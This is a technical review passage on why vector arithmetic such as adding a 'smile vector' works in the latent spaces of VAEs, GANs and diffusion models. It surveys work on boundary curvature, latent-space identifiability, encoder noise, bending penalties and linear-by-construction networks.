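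*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) reports that researchers generally accepted the linear explanation for pixels by then. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested its main assumption on networks made of many linear pieces. The path from an image to its adversarial version crossed many of these pieces, more than a path in a random direction. The paper concludes that this contradicts the assumption. The result rules out exact linearity, but a function made of many short pieces can still be nearly straight overall, so the number of pieces alone does not show how far it bends.

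Adding a constant vector can also fool a classifier because the classifier's boundary is curved. In *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) studied single perturbations that cause a network to misclassify most images. They note that with a linear classifier and two balanced classes, a single vector can fool the classifier on only half of the images, because it pushes the other half further into their own class. In deep networks, they found directions in which the boundary bends around many different images, so even a sideways step moves an image out of its class.

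They identified these directions from 100 CIFAR-10 training images and drew random vectors from the space the directions span. These vectors fooled the network on nearly 85% of new images, though they were only a fifth as long as the random noise needed to fool it on most images. Vectors based on the boundary's normals, which would be the better choice if the boundary were flat, fooled the network less often. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) also attributes universal perturbations to shared directions of high curvature.

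The length rule in latent space works similarly, because its boundary surrounds the short codes. If Creswell and colleagues had only added smiles, a curved boundary like this could have explained their result as well as a flat one.

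## Where linear structure comes from

If the smile vector works because the boundary between smiling and unsmiling codes is nearly flat, that flatness, like any linear structure, must come from the design of the networks, the details of their training, or the images. Training a decoder to produce realistic faces is not enough, because a decoder could produce exactly the same faces from a latent space warped so that every straight line becomes a curve.

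### The same images in bent coordinates

Hauberg (2018), in *Only Bayes should learn a manifold*, rotates every code around the origin by an angle that depends on the code's length r:

θ = sin(πr), in radians

The angle of rotation depends on a code's length. Codes of length 0.5 and 1.5 turn by 57° in opposite directions, while codes of length 1 or 2 stay where they are. Rotation doesn't change a code's length, and a standard Gaussian is the same in every direction, so the rotated codes still follow the prior. If the decoder first undoes the rotation, it generates the same images with the same probabilities.

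Suppose two latent coordinates control a face, z₁ for the smile and z₂ for how far the head turns. In the original space, moving from (0, 0) to (2, 0) widens the smile while the head faces forward. In the new space, the decoder first converts (0.5, 0) to (0.27, −0.42) and (1.5, 0) to (0.81, 1.26). Along the same straight line, the head now turns one way, returns to the centre, turns further the other way and returns to the centre. The boundary between smiles and frowns, originally the line z₁ = 0, becomes a wavy curve.

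A faster rotation would stop constant vectors from working too, even though the generated images would be the same. If the angle were 50r, smiling and unsmiling codes would form thin, interleaved spirals, and adding a vector of length 2 would turn only about half of the unsmiling codes into smiling ones.

Hauberg concludes that when vector arithmetic works in a VAE, this is either "pure luck with little mathematical grounding" or due to unspecified aspects of the model. Luck is an unlikely explanation, since similar vectors work in many models.

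Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying metric structures of deep latent variable models*, proved more generally which distances stay the same under such changes of coordinates. They assume that different codes always decode to different images and that the models compared can produce the same set of images. Geodesic distances are then the same in every model that fits the data equally well. Straight-line distances can be guaranteed to agree only if the decoder's images form a surface without curvature.

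They tested this by training 30 models from different random starting weights and measuring the distances between the same 100 pairs of test images in each. Straight-line distances varied more from model to model than geodesic distances did, for both handwritten digits and CelebA faces. Yet in their CelebA example, straight and geodesic paths gave very similar pictures.

Stretching a latent axis changes many distances but keeps lines straight and hyperplanes flat, so two latent spaces can have different distances without straight lines in one being curved in the other. For the smile vector, we need to know whether the latent spaces of separately trained models differ by more than a linear map.

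### What stays the same after retraining

Asperti and Tonelli (2022), in *Comparing the latent space of generative models*, tested this on CelebA faces. They encoded the same images with two models and used linear regression to predict the second model's codes from the first's. They then decoded the predicted codes with the second model. Their models included a basic VAE, a more advanced one called SVAE and a GAN, for which they trained a separate encoder. The table gives mean squared errors:

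| From | To | Error in the code | Image error, first model alone | Image error after mapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | Another training of the VAE | 0.03 | 0.0073 | 0.0103 |
| SVAE | Another training of the SVAE | 0.20 | 0.0035 | 0.0067 |
| GAN | Another training of the GAN | 0.43 | 0.0284 | 0.0335 |
| VAE | GAN | 0.49 | 0.0073 | 0.0339 |

For comparison, the error between two random faces is 0.116. If retraining picked a new rotation like Hauberg's each time, a linear map could not connect the results this well. For the basic VAE, the map leaves only about 3% of the variation in the codes unexplained, assuming each coordinate has a variance of about 1. For the GAN, it leaves almost half unexplained, although errors by the added encoder may account for some of that.

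Asperti and Tonelli attribute the agreement to the data, since it persists across different networks and training objectives. This is plausible, but their models also shared a Gaussian prior. The agreement also doesn't prove that smiles have a linear boundary in any of these spaces, because two spaces can be curved in the same way. Smiles also affect few pixels, so a mapped face could lose its smile with little effect on the total image error.

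*All Roads Lead to Rome?*, a 2024 comparison of latent spaces, extends this approach to diffusion models and to normalizing flows, which are models built from invertible steps. It fits the maps on 9,000 CelebA images and has to penalise large weights to prevent overfitting when the starting codes come from a flow or a diffusion model. With enough coordinates, a linear map can fit the training images by chance, so it should be judged only by its accuracy on new images.

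How the photographs were prepared may explain part of the agreement. Asperti and Tonelli used aligned faces, cropped to remove most of the background. Alignment puts the mouth in about the same place in every picture, so a smile always changes roughly the same pixels. This reduces the need for a model to represent smiles differently for different faces.

### Noise in the encoder

The noise that a VAE adds to its codes discourages some kinds of bending. If the noise is ε, the decoded image changes by about Jε, where J is the decoder's Jacobian. When the noise in each coordinate is independent, with standard deviation σⱼ, the expected squared change is

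Σⱼ σⱼ² ‖cⱼ‖²

where cⱼ is the j-th column of J. The decoder can reduce this blur by responding less steeply to the code. For a change of a given size, it does best to spread the change evenly. If a pixel has to rise from 0 to 1 over one unit of latent distance, a constant slope has an average square of 1. Staying flat for half the distance and rising with slope 2 for the rest has an average square of 2.

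This preference for even slopes can also make a latent space look flat where there are no data. Hauberg placed codes on a ring and used kernel regression, rather than a neural network, to fit smooth functions mapping them to points in 1,000 dimensions. The shortest paths should have followed the ring, but with a function that extrapolated linearly, they cut almost straight across the empty middle. Shortest paths can therefore be straight because of how a model fills gaps rather than how the data are arranged.

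Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, identified a second effect of the noise. The KL term makes precise codes expensive, and for coordinates that carry information, its cost depends mainly on the product of the standard deviations. With two coordinates and a fixed product σ₁σ₂, the smallest possible blur is

2 σ₁σ₂ ‖c₁‖ ‖c₂‖

Rotating the latent axes can change this minimum without changing the images the decoder produces. In Rolínek and colleagues' example, the squared column lengths are 50 and 3, so the minimum is 24.5 σ₁σ₂. A 45° rotation changes them to 30.5 and 22.5 and raises the minimum to 52.4 σ₁σ₂. They prove that the minimum is lowest when the columns are at right angles, as in principal component analysis.

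The same formula shows why a practical VAE would not learn Hauberg's rotation. Suppose a decoder outputs z₁ and z₂ as two pixel values. Its columns have length 1, so the minimum blur is 2σ₁σ₂. If the decoder first has to undo the rotation, its columns at the code (1, 0) become (1, π) and (0, 1), and the minimum rises to 6.6σ₁σ₂, which is 3.3 times as much blur for the same KL term. The bent space is equally good for an ideal VAE, but not for one whose encoder adds independent noise to each coordinate.

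Rolínek and colleagues measured how far the decoder's most and least sensitive directions were from lining up with the latent axes, with 0 meaning perfect alignment. They also tested a VAE whose noise could be correlated between coordinates, which removes the preference for particular axes:

| Images | VAE | Plain autoencoder | VAE with correlated noise | Random decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple synthetic shapes | 1.08 | 1.62 | 1.73 | 1.86 |
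| Handwritten digits | 1.59 | 1.83 | 1.93 | 2.11 |
| Clothing | 1.36 | 1.87 | 2.02 | 2.11 |

The ordinary VAE aligned best on all three datasets, which supports the proposed mechanism. But on digits, its alignment was much closer to a random decoder's than to perfect alignment.

A smile vector doesn't have to line up with the latent axes. If we rotate the whole latent space by a fixed angle, we can rotate the vector with it and it still works. Perpendicular columns in the decoder's Jacobian don't guarantee a linear boundary between classes either. For example, a decoder that outputs z₁² − z₂² and 2z₁z₂ has perpendicular columns everywhere except at the origin, where both are zero. If the second output sets the curve of a mouth, whether the face smiles depends on the sign of z₁z₂, so no constant vector can reliably produce a smile when added and remove it when subtracted. Encoder noise therefore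 penalizes some curved layouts but still allows some in which constant vectors fail.

The noise isn't necessary for smooth interpolation either. *From Points to Spheres* (2025) shows smooth transitions between digits in a plain autoencoder with 128 latent coordinates and no noise. Adding a small amount to eight of the coordinates hardly changes the picture, while adding a large amount can turn it black. These are only a few examples, but they suggest that neural networks often produce gradual transitions without the KL term.

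GANs have no encoder noise to discourage Hauberg's rotation. The discriminator receives only images, so the rotation doesn't change the training loss unless the loss has an extra term that depends on the latent coordinates. The nearly flat boundaries that Shen and colleagues found in PGGAN must therefore have another cause, such as the kinds of functions the generator learns most easily.

### Linear pieces and penalties on bending

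Many decoders use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Such a decoder is exactly linear within any region of latent space where the same units stay active, apart from any nonlinear function applied to its final output. Adding a vector within that region changes every image by the same pattern of pixels.

This does not extend to the whole latent space. The function ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z) equals |z|, so adding 1 to z raises the output by 1 for positive z and lowers it by 1 for z below −1. With enough pieces, a ReLU network can approximate any continuous function over a limited range, including the product rule. Linear pieces help only if they are large compared with the added vector or neighbouring pieces have similar slopes.

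StyleGAN2, the successor to StyleGAN, has a training penalty that acts more directly on the latent space. It draws a random image y of pure noise and penalises

(‖Jᵀy‖ − a)²

where J is the generator's Jacobian at a code in W and a is a running average of ‖Jᵀy‖. The penalty is smallest when a latent step of a given length changes the pixels by the same amount in every direction and from every code. The metric would then be constant and the latent space flat. In practice the penalty only pushes the generator towards this ideal, and Zaher and colleagues still found distorted images in the middle of straight lines in StyleGAN2. Even a perfectly flat space can have a circular class boundary.

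Braunsmann, Rajković and colleagues (2024), in *Convergent autoencoder approximation of low bending and low distortion manifold embeddings*, build on a method from their earlier conference paper that penalises bending as well as distortion. For two nearby images, x and y, they train the encoder to meet two conditions:

- The straight-line distance between the two codes should match the true distance between the images.
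- The code of the average image should lie halfway between the two codes.

The second condition is needed because a surface can be crumpled, like a sheet of paper, without changing any lengths along it. In experiments, adding the bending penalty made the latent surface significantly smoother than penalizing distortion alone, and linear interpolation worked well between images that were not too far apart.

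The method requires the true distance and average for each training pair. These are available for one of the paper's datasets, which shows the shadow of a sundial for every position of a light on a hemisphere. The average of two images is the image with the light halfway between their two light positions. There is no comparable formula for the average of two faces.

The sundial also shows that a flat boundary between classes may not be enough for vector addition to work. If the codes form a hemisphere, a plane can separate lights on the left from lights on the right, but adding a constant vector moves most codes off the hemisphere, to points the decoder was not trained on.

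### Networks that are linear by construction

A more drastic approach is to make part of the autoencoder linear. Pottier, Lesueur and Thorin (2026), in *Partially Linear Autoencoders for Manifold Learning and Dimensionality Reduction*, compared all four combinations of linear and nonlinear encoders and decoders. The table shows their reconstruction errors on handwritten digits, scaled so that the worst model, which had a single latent coordinate, scores 1,000:

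| Encoder | Decoder | 8 coordinates | 64 coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear | Nonlinear | 340 | 50 |
| Linear | Nonlinear | 407 | 51 |
| Nonlinear | Linear | 602 | 157 |
| Linear | Linear | 602 | 148 |

Accuracy drops only slightly with a linear encoder but a great deal with a linear decoder. When the decoder is linear, the code that gives the smallest squared error is a linear function of the image, so a nonlinear encoder cannot do better than a linear one.

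With a linear decoder, every latent vector is a shared direction, because adding it to any encoding adds exactly the same pattern of pixels to the image. But a linear decoder with only 8 coordinates produces blurry digits, so good reconstructions from so few numbers require a nonlinear decoder.

With a linear encoder, the midpoint between two codes is the code of the pixel average of the two images, so the decoder has to make a sensible picture from the code of two overlaid images. Any hyperplane that separates the codes of two classes corresponds to one that separates their raw pixels, so the encoder cannot make classes linearly separable if they were not already so in the images. Pottier and colleagues measured only reconstruction, so it is unknown how well adding constant vectors would work in these models.

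Berman, Hallak and Shocher (2025), in *Who Said Neural Networks Aren't Linear?*, keep the whole network nonlinear in the ordinary sense but redefine addition. Their Linearizer places a matrix A between two invertible neural networks:

f(x) = g_y⁻¹(A g_x(x))

To add two inputs in the new sense, we apply g_x to both, add the results and apply the inverse of g_x. We add outputs the same way, using g_y. The function f is exactly linear under these operations.

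A simple case is f(x) = x³ for positive numbers, with the logarithm as both g_x and g_y and multiplication by 3 as A. The new "sum" of 2 and 5 is their product, 10. The function is linear in this sense because the cube of a product is the product of the cubes, so 10³ = 2³ × 5³.

Berman and colleagues used this design to speed up a generative model that normally turns noise into an image over many steps. Because each step is linear under the new addition, they could multiply the matrices in advance and generate an image in one step. The result differed from the step-by-step version by a mean squared error of only 0.0003. The Fréchet inception distance was 131 for 100 steps combined into one and 127 for 100 separate steps. Both scores are poor, and they say that image quality is not yet competitive. They also interpolated between real images, but they give examples rather than a success rate.

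The Linearizer can fit any finite set of training examples to arbitrary precision, so being linear under a redefined addition restricts a model very little. Even Hauberg's curved latent space is linear if we redefine addition to follow the curves. Creswell and colleagues added their smile vector with ordinary addition, so their explanation requires linearity under that operation.

### Image autoencoders in latent diffusion

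The VAEs used in latent diffusion models are a harder case for the 2017 explanation. In *Projected Coupled Diffusion for Test-Time Constrained Joint Generation*, Luan, Goh and colleagues (2025) interpolated between photographs of faces in the VAE of Stable Diffusion 2.1. Straight lines gave plausible faces throughout for three pairs with the same pose and layout, but the images in the middle were implausible for three pairs with different poses or layouts. Spherical interpolation also required close alignment, so the midpoint's shorter length cannot be the whole problem.

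Luan and colleagues see this as consistent with earlier work in which realistic transitions follow curved paths. A simpler explanation may be the layout of the codes. This VAE turns a 512 by 512 pixel image into a 64 by 64 grid with four numbers at each position, so each position mainly describes a small patch of the image. Averaging two codes averages the patches at the same position, so if one face is further to the left, its eye may be averaged with the other face's cheek, much as in a pixel average.

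On this account, the interpolations fail partly because the decoder is too close to linear. The measurements in *On Color Alignment in VAE Latent Spaces and Its Applications* fit this explanation. The 200-number codes in the smile experiment had no such grid, so one coordinate could affect the whole face.

Even between aligned faces, the points on a straight line may not be equally likely under the diffusion model that works in this latent space, although the decoder can turn them into good faces. Luan and colleagues measured the direction in which the diffusion model would push codes lying between two aligned portraits. It was almost always towards the same portrait, so samples restricted to the line collapsed towards that end.

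When interpolating linearly between the noise vectors from which generation starts, the problem is instead that the intermediate vectors are too short, and averaging more vectors makes it worse. The average of n independent vectors is only 1/√n times as long as each of them, or 32% for ten. *Addressing degeneracies in latent interpolation for diffusion models* (2025) averages the latent vectors of several images and finds that the output quickly breaks down because of this lost length. Rescaling can correct the length, but it would not align two faces in the VAE's grid.

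Some current models also offer a choice of latent space. *LeDiFlow* (2025) uses a learned latent space and a network that maps Gaussian codes into it. A straight line in the learned space can cross regions with little or no data, so the method also interpolates between the Gaussian codes and maps the results into the learned space, where they form a curved path. StyleGAN offers a similar choice between Z and W, and a vector that works in one may not work in the other.

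We therefore can't assume that the 2017 explanation applies to "the latent space" of a current image generator. Adding a constant vector to an encoding from Stable Diffusion's VAE changes the same grid positions in every image. It might add a smile to centred portraits, but if a face is 80 pixels further to the left, its mouth is ten grid positions away from where the vector acts. We could test this by learning a smile vector from aligned faces and measuring how its success rate falls as the faces move away from the centre.
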